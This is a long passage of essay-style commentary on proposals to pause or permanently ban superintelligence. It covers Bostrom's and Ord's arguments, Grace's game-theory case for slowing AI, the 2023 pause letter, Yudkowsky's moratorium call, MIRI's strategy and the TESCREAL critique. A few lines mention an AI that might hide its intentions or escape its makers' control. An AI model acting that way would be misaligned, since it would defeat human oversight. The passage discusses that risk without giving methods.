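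The conjecture is plausible as long as "eventually" can mean thousands of years. It is less helpful to anyone planning a treaty, who needs to know what will happen in the next fifty. It is also about capabilities, which people do not always use. Biologists have probably been able to attempt cloning a human being for years, but no one is known to have succeeded. Laws can also reduce a technology's commercial potential, since a product that is illegal almost everywhere attracts few investors.

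### Ord's long reflection

Toby Ord, who had worked with Bostrom on the reversal test, made the impersonal argument more widely known in *The Precipice* (2020). He proposed that humanity first reach "existential security", where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterward try to create that future.

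Ord's order of work follows from Bostrom's calculations. If the future could last for billions of years, a few centuries spent thinking would use up almost none of it, while a hasty mistake could ruin all of it. Bostrom had illustrated the danger in 2013 with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, the future they chose might look wonderful and turn out to be a terrible waste. A superintelligence that did exactly as people asked would be rather like that genie.

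Ord also counted the complete renunciation of technological progress as a catastrophe, one of several bad futures that people might choose willingly. One reason he gave, which doesn't involve settling the galaxies, was that a humanity that never developed any further would eventually fall victim to a natural disaster. But this is an argument against giving up all new technology. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow better telescopes and rockets, and Bostrom noted that any country with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids.

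Ord's estimates also help show how long people could safely wait. For the next hundred years, he put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together. If natural disasters were the only danger, humanity could wait about 10,000 years before the risk added up to one percentage point. At Ord's estimate, the risk from engineered pandemics would reach one point in about thirty years. Bostrom's ten million years measured how much safety is worth, and it would be very bad advice about how long to wait in a world this dangerous.

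Suppose that a hundred-year ban would cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 5. If a superintelligence would have ended the danger of pandemics at once, the ban would give up about three of those five percentage points. The ban would still be worthwhile, but only just, and a second century of waiting would need to make AI safer still. Governments could make the ban more worthwhile by using the time to prevent pandemics, which is the practical reason for putting existential security first.

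The weak point of the long reflection is that the rest of the world would have to stop developing more capable machines until it ended. Companies and armies would still want those machines, and only a very strong agreement could hold them back. People would also need a way to tell when the reflection was over. Ord offered no procedure for this, and it is hard to imagine one that Kass and Max More would both accept.

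Sincere reflection might also end in a decision never to build superintelligence. Bostrom even said that humanity should ideally keep the ability to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation showed this to be best. Someone who accepts that can hardly object in principle to forgoing superintelligence after the same deliberation. On this view, the mistake would be to make the decision permanent now, when very few people have thought about it for long.

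### Whether a good future needs superintelligence

Someone can care a great deal about future generations without thinking that they need a superintelligence. Bostrom quoted a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. Humanity could still have that billion years without ever building a superintelligence.

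Bostrom also made the case for preventing extinction by counting only future lives on Earth. If there could be 10^16 of them, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would still save a hundred million lives on average. So the argument for caution works even if nobody ever leaves the planet. The argument that permanent restraint would be a catastrophe has to assume much more, namely that a future of 10^16 lives would be a dismal failure compared with what might have been, and that people couldn't reach the larger future without superintelligence.

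The second assumption is doubtful. Bostrom based his cautious 2003 estimate on ordinary human beings living around other stars, and the automated probes he expected to do the settling might not need to be smarter than people at everything. Doctors might also extend healthy life with narrow AI, though probably more slowly. A superintelligence would help most with the hardest problems, such as designing defences against weapons that no human had thought of. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, an invention that is easy to make, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. If the urn contains one, people might not survive it without a superintelligence, and even with one they might not survive unless they could stop every reckless person from using the invention.

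Some people also value the future without adding up lives. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe loyalty to humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the pursuit of knowledge, the arts and a more just society. Bostrom inferred that Adams would have a strong reason to prevent an existential catastrophe. His inference clearly holds for extinction, which would end the project, but less clearly for a society that gave up superintelligence and kept making music and proving theorems for another million years. Adams cared about continuity between the past and the future, and such a society might preserve it better than a civilisation of minds running on computers around distant stars.

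### Whether "never" can last

A permanent ban would have to survive every election, war and change of mind for as long as there were people. If it had a 1 per cent chance of failing or being repealed each year, it would last a century on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom made the general point that the longer the period we consider, the less likely humanity is to stay on a plateau. Sooner or later it will either reach technological maturity or collapse.

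On the impersonal view, delaying superintelligence by a century would do almost no harm, which weakens the charge that a ban would be a catastrophe. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ban never ended would be as bad as a delay of a million years, so people who accept the argument have a strong reason to include a way to end the ban in any treaty.

The prospect that the ban will fail isn't reassuring either. A ban that ends because scientists have found a way to make superintelligence safe will have served its purpose, but one that ends because a government has secretly built a machine it doesn't understand will only have delayed the catastrophe. A permanent ban would need something stronger than an ordinary treaty to enforce it, and Bostrom warned that such power would itself be dangerous. A body that could monitor everyone on Earth and censor dangerous knowledge indefinitely might become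 a tyranny, and surveillance and mind-altering drugs might make it impossible to overthrow. His warning is fair, but it applies most when one person can build the forbidden thing alone. Inspectors who had to watch only a few chip factories and large data centres would need much less power.

### What people who never exist can lose

Critics of the impersonal view have objected most strongly to its counting people who will never exist. On the person-affecting view, a humanity that stays on Earth does no more wrong to the 10^52 people it never creates than a childless couple does to the child they never had. Most of the catastrophe in Bostrom's calculation disappears on that view.

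In 2003 Bostrom worked out what someone with a person-affecting view should do instead. Extinction would take perhaps forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be terrible, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several. Preventing it would matter much more if there were even a 1 per cent chance of any of them living long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, since they might then live for billions of years. But they would have to survive until the technology arrived, so the person-affecting view gives them a reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

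In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again concluded that a person-affecting view favours speed. *Superintelligence 27* added that this preference should weaken as people's other prospects improve. If doctors were already likely to extend lives greatly without superintelligence, people now alive would have much more to lose in a catastrophe and less reason to gamble. In a 2026 paper, two decades after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom returned to the trade-off between speed and safety for people now alive.

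In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) wanted humanity to reach its full potential "eventually", but also soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of the benefits. They left readers to decide how much weight to give each aim. They noted in a footnote that some selfish people would want delay. Someone who cares little about the distant future of her own life might prefer superintelligence to arrive just before she would otherwise die, so that she risked as few of her remaining good years as possible. A healthy woman of twenty-five and a dying woman of seventy could therefore want very different dates.

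Bostrom mentioned in a note an odd consequence of the person-affecting view, which counts only harm to particular people. A worldwide ban would change where people worked and whom they met, and so which children they had. After a few generations, nearly everyone alive would owe their existence partly to the ban, so it couldn't have made them worse off. On this view, a permanent ban would wrong hardly anyone born long after it began. But each new generation would still face illness and death. If a safe superintelligence had become possible by then, keeping the ban would harm the people alive, even on the person-affecting view, and the same would be true for every later generation.

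The same feature counts against the person-affecting view in other cases. Suppose a government uses up all the fertile soil to make one century rich, and its policy also changes who is born afterwards. The later people live in poverty, but they would not have existed under a better policy, so the government's policy makes none of them worse off. Most of us still think the government did something wrong, and the natural explanation is that it made the future worse, whoever lives in it.

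Adding up the value of lives also has a troubling implication. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, at 100 units of happiness each, would have a total of one trillion units. Twenty trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 units each, would have two trillion. Someone who cares only about the total must prefer the second world, a result that Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. An argument that depends on 10^52 lives is especially exposed to this objection because it relies almost entirely on the number of people.

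Bostrom had a partial reply. He expected people with advanced technology to have very good lives, and he argued that his conclusion would hold if just one substantial part of what makes the future valuable could be added up across people. He didn't claim that only the total matters. Some people reject even that modest requirement. The philosopher James Lenman argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it doesn't happen too soon. Someone who agreed with him would see little reason to regret a humanity that stayed on Earth and ended there.

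The calculations also depend on whether the future lives would be good. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since most people think that present lives are worth living. But minds that run on computers might live differently from us, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worried that competing countries might weaken the rules protecting digital workers from mistreatment. If most of the 10^52 lives were miserable, the calculations in *Astronomical Waste* would instead imply that building a superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

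Few people are certain which of these views is right. Someone who thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the impersonal view was correct might still feel bound to follow it, because so many more lives are at stake if it is. By that reasoning, people should almost always follow whichever theory counts the most lives. Bostrom admitted that such reasoning had unresolved problems and that nobody knew exactly how to act under moral uncertainty. He suggested, more persuasively, that people who are unsure of their ultimate aims should keep their options open until they understand those aims better. This counts against an irreversible ban, and even more heavily against building a superintelligence too soon, because a later parliament can repeal a law but might have no power over a machine more capable than all its members.

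## 2022 to 2024: from the pause letter to a worldwide halt

Bostrom's arithmetic implied that even a thirty-year pause would be well worth it if it made superintelligence slightly safer. Yet few people working on AI safety asked for a pause before 2022. People in the field tried to solve alignment, or at least to avoid speeding up AI themselves, and most thought that slowing everyone else down was hopeless.

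Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, made fun of this attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her caricature, some people spend fifteen years trying to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" and give up. When somebody suggests stopping others from building the dangerous kind, they reply that getting so many people to cooperate is unrealistic. Grace was not certain that slowing AI was a good idea, but she objected to the double standard of tackling enormous technical problems with enthusiasm while dismissing political ones at a glance.

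### Why slowing AI seemed hopeless

Several of the objections she had collected resemble Vinge's argument from 1993. The blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out that safety advocates would mostly slow down the more careful American companies, so more reckless developers would build advanced AI first. He also doubted that the whole world could agree on anything so difficult. Many people who built AI were also friends of the safety researchers, who might lose their friends' goodwill by campaigning against their work.

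Yudkowsky was just as pessimistic. In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, he wrote that "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI'" because the necessary chips were everywhere and the methods kept improving. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought restraint by the leaders would only postpone the disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

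Some people also had personal reasons. Someone who expected superintelligence to bring a very long and healthy life might hate to be in the last generation that died without it. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, or found the problem of building a mind too interesting to give up.

### Grace's answers

Grace replied that people turn down valuable technologies all the time. According to her, from the 1970s to the 2000s American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, which killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries have refrained from cloning people or editing the genes that children inherit, although no treaty required them to. Even technologies that nobody opposes can be delayed for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

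These cases are good evidence that commercial pressure is weaker than people assume. They are less useful as evidence about military pressure, since a country that leaves a vaccine untested doesn't risk losing a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. The world has kept the number of nuclear states small but has not persuaded most of them to disarm.

She also questioned whether countries developing AI are in an arms race at all. Imagine two players who each have ten units of wealth and can spend one on building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, so it always pays to build. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything. On average, a player gains or loses these amounts:

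| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever the other does, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to cheat. With these payoffs, this holds only when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range a player should always build, and above it a player should never build.

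Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that extinction is much worse than they imply. If it were ten times as bad as losing everything to a rival, the lower threshold would fall from 45 to about 8 per cent. The upper threshold would stay at 90 per cent, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. That assumption is unrealistic, since two companies racing would both have less time for safety. But the game shows why a government that takes extinction seriously might still race if it expects its rival to build, and why it would want a way to check what the rival is doing.

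In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of its safety work also protects the other side. Grace tried a case that seems to favour racing. An unaligned AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival cared nothing for safety, and the rival was somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The best choice was still to put all effort into safety, because this made the likely winner half safe. She thought the model was probably not very good, and it relies on the rival using the other side's safety research.

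She thought even a delay of a year or two would be worthwhile, because safety research could continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about the pandemic in February 2020.

She gave much less attention to the opposite fear, that a halt might last forever. One objection she listed was that safety advocates could hardly mean to "build powerful AI never and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". She answered that delay is probably finite by default, and that the idea of never restarting research sounded so wild that she must be missing some of the reasoning.

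Another of her answers gives a reason to take that fear more seriously. Critics worried that ignorant regulators would write bad rules, and Grace replied that regulators can slow a field down without understanding it, because obstructing something is easier than making it work. That seems right, but regulators do need to understand a field to know when to stop obstructing it. A government could therefore ban superintelligence without being able to judge when to lift the ban.

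By "slowing down" she meant several things, including halting some kinds of work until people were highly confident it was safe. She accepted that this might mean never building some systems, if they were inherently unsafe. She compared refusing an AI that would probably destroy the world to refusing radioactive toothpaste, which suggests she would have had little regret about giving up such systems. She did expect to lose something personally by waiting for a safe AI, but thought narrow AI might provide many of the same medical benefits in the meantime.

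### Six months

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

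The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause by all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It did not ask for a ban on all AI development, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained. Other AI research could continue, and people could keep using existing systems.

The laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Any system that complied should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with politicians on new regulators, tracking of large collections of chips, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. This was a lot to do in half a year, and the letter did not cover what would happen if the rules weren't ready.

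The Future of Life Institute's open letter combined a pause with a conditional ban. Training could resume after six months, but the letter also said that people should develop powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Companies could have resumed training in September 2023 without having learned anything if only the date counted, but the halt might have lasted for decades if they also had to meet the confidence condition.

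The letter also leaves unclear whether its signatories would have regretted a permanent halt. Its "flourishing future with AI" was a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy systems that already existed. It left open whether we should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so people who wanted such minds in fifty years and people who never wanted them could both sign.

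A footnote to the pause letter gave examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause": human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous. Only gain-of-function research fits the word "pause" well, because the United States stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed the funding again in 2017. The bans on cloning people have mostly stayed in place, and presumably few signatories wanted eugenics to resume. A reader who suspected that a pause on AI would never end could have cited the footnote as evidence.

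No leading company paused.

### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He reasoned that getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and that learning to make a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that this work would be harder than most research because a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

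Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would close the largest data centres, track every specialised chip sold, and limit the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He might have allowed AI that worked only on biology and never learned to talk or plan, but he would have dropped that exception if it complicated the moratorium. A year earlier he had thought restraint useless unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. His proposal nearly met that condition, though it left people free to think of better algorithms.

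Yudkowsky's most controversial passage was about enforcement. If a country outside the agreement were building a large data centre, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. In replies to *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader put the chance of doom under 20 per cent and called the plan insane at those odds. Another recalled that Israel had bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Those precedents support using force against a small state that hides a data centre, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if the data centre were in China.

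Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite" moratorium, which need not mean a permanent one. He gave no end date and no test for lifting it, but he did hint at a condition. In a passage that Futurism quotes, he wrote that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. The moratorium would presumably last until people had those things, but he didn't say who would decide when they did. He wrote about the danger, so a TIME reader could easily have missed that he had wanted a superintelligence since his teens.

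Readers on the forum LessWrong responded to the thirty-year figure. One reply to *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* called so long a delay impossible, which would mean that everyone was doomed anyway. Another reader, who supported a halt, probably would not have committed to more than thirty years. A third argued that someone who mainly cared about people now alive, and thought that only superintelligence could stop ageing, would see the halt as mass killing. He put the toll at 1.9 to 3.8 billion. Both figures are too high for ageing alone, because a little over 60 million people die each year from all causes, or about 1.9 billion over thirty years. But on his assumptions even a much smaller toll would be a very great loss.

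One LessWrong reader suggested a conditional pledge, under which laboratories and governments would promise to stop only if enough of the others stopped too. In his draft, the signatories also stated that a safe AGI would be extremely valuable and that they were not trying to stop progress. The pledge suits Grace's game well because a player who makes it never risks holding back alone. It would still need inspectors, because a player could make the promise and build in secret.

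### The debate over a pause that might not end

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people looking for the most effective ways to do good, held a debate on pausing AI. Supporters wanted time for safety research, better laws and public discussion. Opponents argued that the extra time might help less than it seemed, and that a pause might be hard to end.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* mainly argued that a pause would harm the alignment research it was meant to help. The essay held that alignment and capabilities work are almost inseparable, because researchers learn about alignment by studying capable systems. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The results were poor. By MIRI's later account, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research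 programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

However, a pause on training anything larger than GPT-4 would not take researchers back to 2019, because they would still have GPT-4, which nobody understood well. The earlier failures may also have happened because so few people were working on the problem, since a reader who replied to MIRI estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment. The objection is much stronger against Yudkowsky's proposal, which would close the largest data centres and keep lowering the limit on training.

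The second worry was a surge of progress once the pause ended. If the price of computing halved every two years, and the computing needed to train an AI halved every nine months as algorithms improved, the same money would buy almost twice as much effective training after six months. After five years it would buy nearly 600 times as much, and a company could jump straight to a system far beyond anything people had tested. AI researchers call this a compute overhang. A pause would probably slow these improvements, because fewer people would buy AI chips or look for better algorithms, and governments could raise the limit in small steps. But a government that saw the overhang growing might well become more reluctant to lift the limit.

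Some people fear overshooting, in which those who wanted a delay end up with a permanent ban. One contributor to the debate estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear plants for three months, then decided to phase out nuclear power altogether. It closed its last reactors in April 2023. By contrast, biologists who suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 soon allowed them again under safety rules.

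The same contributor doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe within decades, since a dangerous one might hide its intentions. But a very long ban would need a world government with intrusive powers, because training would become very cheap. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive and their price then halved every two or three years, they would return to their old price in seven to ten years.

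These two arguments partly cancel out. If cheap chips would defeat an ordinary treaty, the treaty wouldn't last forever, and only a worldwide police state could make the ban permanent. The estimate of 10 to 50 per cent also covers a ban lasting fifteen years, but someone with an impersonal view should worry mainly about a permanent ban, which must be much less likely. That smaller chance could still matter. In the earlier example, where a ban halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a chance of about 5 per cent that it became permanent was enough to cancel the benefit.

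A worldwide ban may be even harder to end than the German example suggests. Germans can watch France run nuclear plants and change their minds, but under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no country would have one whose benefits the others could see.

### What MIRI wanted before lifting the halt

In January 2024 MIRI made policy its first priority. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge, and its "justified confidence" in that knowledge, had "drastically changed", and until people could keep such systems away from malicious or careless users. Unlike Yudkowsky's article, the strategy stated what would end the halt and covered misuse as well as misalignment.

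MIRI had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, but had become somewhat more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article had been the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had opened a meeting on AI by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI wanted governments at least to build an "off switch" if they would not agree to a halt yet, meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to shut development down later.

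The communications strategy that followed in May had the heading "Shut it Down". In a footnote to the heading on its site, MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic", but that humanity should build them only once it knows how to do so safely. In January MIRI had called the same outcome "an enormous tragedy", also in a footnote. Someone who heard only the slogan could easily think MIRI opposed superintelligence in any form.

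MIRI admitted that its condition would be hard to apply, since regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to proceed. It mentioned a way around this that Soares had proposed, in which researchers could stop trying to build AGI and work instead on copying human brains into computers or making people more intelligent. Success would be easier to recognise, because teachers can test whether a woman whose intelligence has been enhanced now solves problems she couldn't solve before, and her friends can tell whether she is still herself. Nobody has a comparable test of whether an AI that behaves well today would still do so if it became more powerful than its makers.

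Soares and Yudkowsky went further, and thought people should not attempt alignment with their present abilities but leave it to more intelligent successors. That would probably take at least a generation, because a child born from an embryo selected for intelligence would need more than twenty years to become a researcher. The rest of humanity would then have to trust these successors about when to lift the ban. Kass would have objected to the plan even if it worked. Bostrom had warned that research on copying brains might teach engineers to build a dangerous brain-like AI before anyone could copy a brain.

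Not all of MIRI's staff agreed with the strategy. One wrote in a note to the January document that research was still MIRI's greater strength, and that MIRI should help develop safety standards. Several others were more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky and Soares.

A critic who replied to MIRI's communications strategy on LessWrong put the risk of extinction below 20 per cent and expected AI to be very good for people now alive. He complained that MIRI's theory made no new predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Others defended MIRI by pointing out that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months' time. Another reader answered that those scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that people can check those forecasts. If MIRI can't say what people should expect to see on the way to disaster, it will also find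 it hard to say what they would have to see before they could safely end a halt.

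## 2023 to 2025: the TESCREAL critique

While MIRI's critics on LessWrong doubted its forecast of disaster, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres objected to the future MIRI hoped for if the disaster never came. Gebru helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres had been a longtermist philosopher before deciding that longtermism was deeply harmful. In 2023, Gebru and Torres argued that one cluster of ideologies lay behind both the race to build AGI and much of the movement that warned against it.

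They named the cluster TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven parts. The definitions below are close to those in Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which rejects most of the critique. The last column gives one well-known supporter of each part.

| Ideology | What its supporters think | A supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should develop and use technology to live far longer and become far more capable | Nick Bostrom |
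| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman minds | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence in the next few decades | Yudkowsky in the 1990s |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism | Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky, who founded the community |
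| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible | Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | William MacAskill, a philosopher |

The rationalists in TESCREAL are an internet community with little connection to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. The cosmists are real people, unlike the faction in de Garis's imagined war, though both groups want to build godlike machines.

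### Eugenics, money and utopia

Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They drew on the writings of people who wanted to build AGI, on reporting about who funded whom, and on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that they divided eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. In the United States, state governments forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres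 placed the seven ideologies in this wave.

They traced the connection through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The paper also says that old prejudices survive in the new movements, citing their preoccupation with IQ and their support for Charles Murray. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book suggesting that genes may partly explain the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans. Bostrom provided more evidence of this kind in January 2023, when he apologised for a 1996 email to the extropians' list that used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

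The movements also share people and money. Gebru and Torres write that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, each belong to several of them, and that present and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements.

Gebru and Torres thought the movements shared a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse, in which an aligned AGI would solve all our problems and a misaligned one would kill us. Both beliefs make AGI the most important thing in the world, so someone who fears a bad one may decide to build a good one first. This helps explain why people who think AGI could kill everyone start companies to develop it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many of them interested in AGI and helped DeepMind get funding.

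*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, takes up this argument. It dismisses the "temporary calls to stop AGI development" and says that the threat of apocalypse drives these people to develop AGI first. That claim was true of MIRI when it expected to have to build the first superintelligence itself, but MIRI now builds no AI and asks governments to stop everyone who does.

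The First Monday paper also makes an argument about testing that is separate from eugenics. Its abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, says that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. A company that makes a program to find tumours in X-rays can compare the program's answers with doctors' answers on thousands of X-rays and measure how often the program is wrong. But no list of tests can be complete for a system that is supposed to do anything anyone asks. Gebru and Torres therefore wanted researchers to build well-defined systems instead.

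Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a virus, but passing those tests wouldn't show that it was safe in situations nobody had thought of. So if Gebru and Torres are right, no amount of testing could meet a condition like the one in the 2023 pause letter, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A ban with that condition would last until somebody found another way to prove safety.

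The paper accused companies of using talk of safety to avoid responsibility for harm they were already doing. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that the movement's attitudes lead to systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that such critics also suspect that rich people worry about extinction because few of AI's smaller harms would reach them. That may well explain why some people care more about extinction than about biased software, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

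### Torres's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

After Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025, Torres reviewed it in Truthdig and applied the critique to people who were asking for a worldwide halt. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares oppose superintelligence only for now, that their book leaves this out, and that they use "humanity" and "extinction" in a sense that would let posthumans replace us without that counting as extinction.

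Yudkowsky and Soares do oppose superintelligence only for now, as MIRI's 2024 footnote shows. But Truthdig also says they want to build it "as quickly as possible", which was true of Yudkowsky in 1999 but is not true today. By 2023 he was calling for a moratorium that might need to last thirty years.

The complaint about what the book omits is partly fair. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday". They add that the page's topic, whether other minds matter as well as human ones, didn't seem important for the book's core argument. Whether it is important depends on what the reader has to decide. A voter wondering whether governments should stop the companies next year doesn't need to know what Yudkowsky hopes for in 2200, because a rogue machine would be equally deadly to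 her either way. But she might also be asked to support a treaty that somebody can end, and then she would want to know that the people advising on when to end it look forward to "building new minds that surpass humanity". Torres quotes the book as saying that humanity "could still decide not to build it", and most readers would not guess that Yudkowsky and Soares would regret that decision if it were final.

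### Terminal and final extinction

Torres's remaining charge depends on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, and final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no successors. In an earlier version of this distinction, published in Salon (2023), Torres counted at least six kinds of human extinction.

If a virus killed everyone next year, our species would undergo both terminal and final extinction, because nobody would come after us. If people instead gradually replaced their bodies and brains with machines over three centuries, until the last unmodified human died of old age, that would be terminal but not final extinction. Our descendants would still be alive, in a form we might not recognise.

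Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and their wording gives this some support. Torres quotes them writing that humanity "should not go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves room for a replacement that isn't bleak. On their website, they hope for a future in which "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside strange new civilisations.

Torres calls this usage a "linguistic trick". But *‘Humanity’*, a philosophy paper on what the word means, quotes Torres writing in 2023 that "humanity" and "extinction" have many "equally legitimate" definitions. Bostrom had also published his broad definition, which refers to intelligent life from Earth, in 2002. So the definition is neither improper nor secret. A bestseller that uses it without explanation may still mislead readers, who will take "human extinction" to mean their grandchildren dying,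 not becoming something else.

The review also says that our species will die out whether we build an uncontrollable superintelligence or a controllable one, so that "the outcome is the same either way". The outcome is the same only for the species. An uncontrollable machine that killed everyone would end eight billion lives, while a slow, voluntary change into posthumans might end none. Few people regard the disappearance of *Homo erectus*, whose descendants lived on, as a tragedy.

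The most important question is whether people who wanted to stay human could do so. Torres expects posthumans to push them aside. That fear is reasonable, because people who stayed human would depend on the goodwill of beings far more powerful than themselves. But it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and we can't settle it by appealing to the dictionary meaning of "extinction".

### What Yudkowsky said, and to whom

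Torres's best evidence that Yudkowsky doesn't care about the human species is three spoken remarks. In a late 2024 conversation with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, Yudkowsky said he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the replacement "won't be better".

Torres takes the second remark from an exchange with Daniel Faggella, who thinks humanity should create a worthy successor to itself. The exchange is probably *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, Faggella's interview with Yudkowsky for a podcast that asks its guests what should come "after man". In that interview, Yudkowsky considered a case in which sacrificing all of humanity was the only way, and a reliable way, to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. He said he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but added that nobody actually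 faces it.

It would be unfair to quote this as a plan, and Torres reports that Yudkowsky denied facing the choice. Still, the answer matters because Yudkowsky's refusal to gamble with humanity in the real world rests on his view that the gamble would fail and that there is a better way to get what he wants. De Garis thought that never building his artilects would be worse than human extinction, while someone like Kass would refuse the gamble even if it were certain to succeed.

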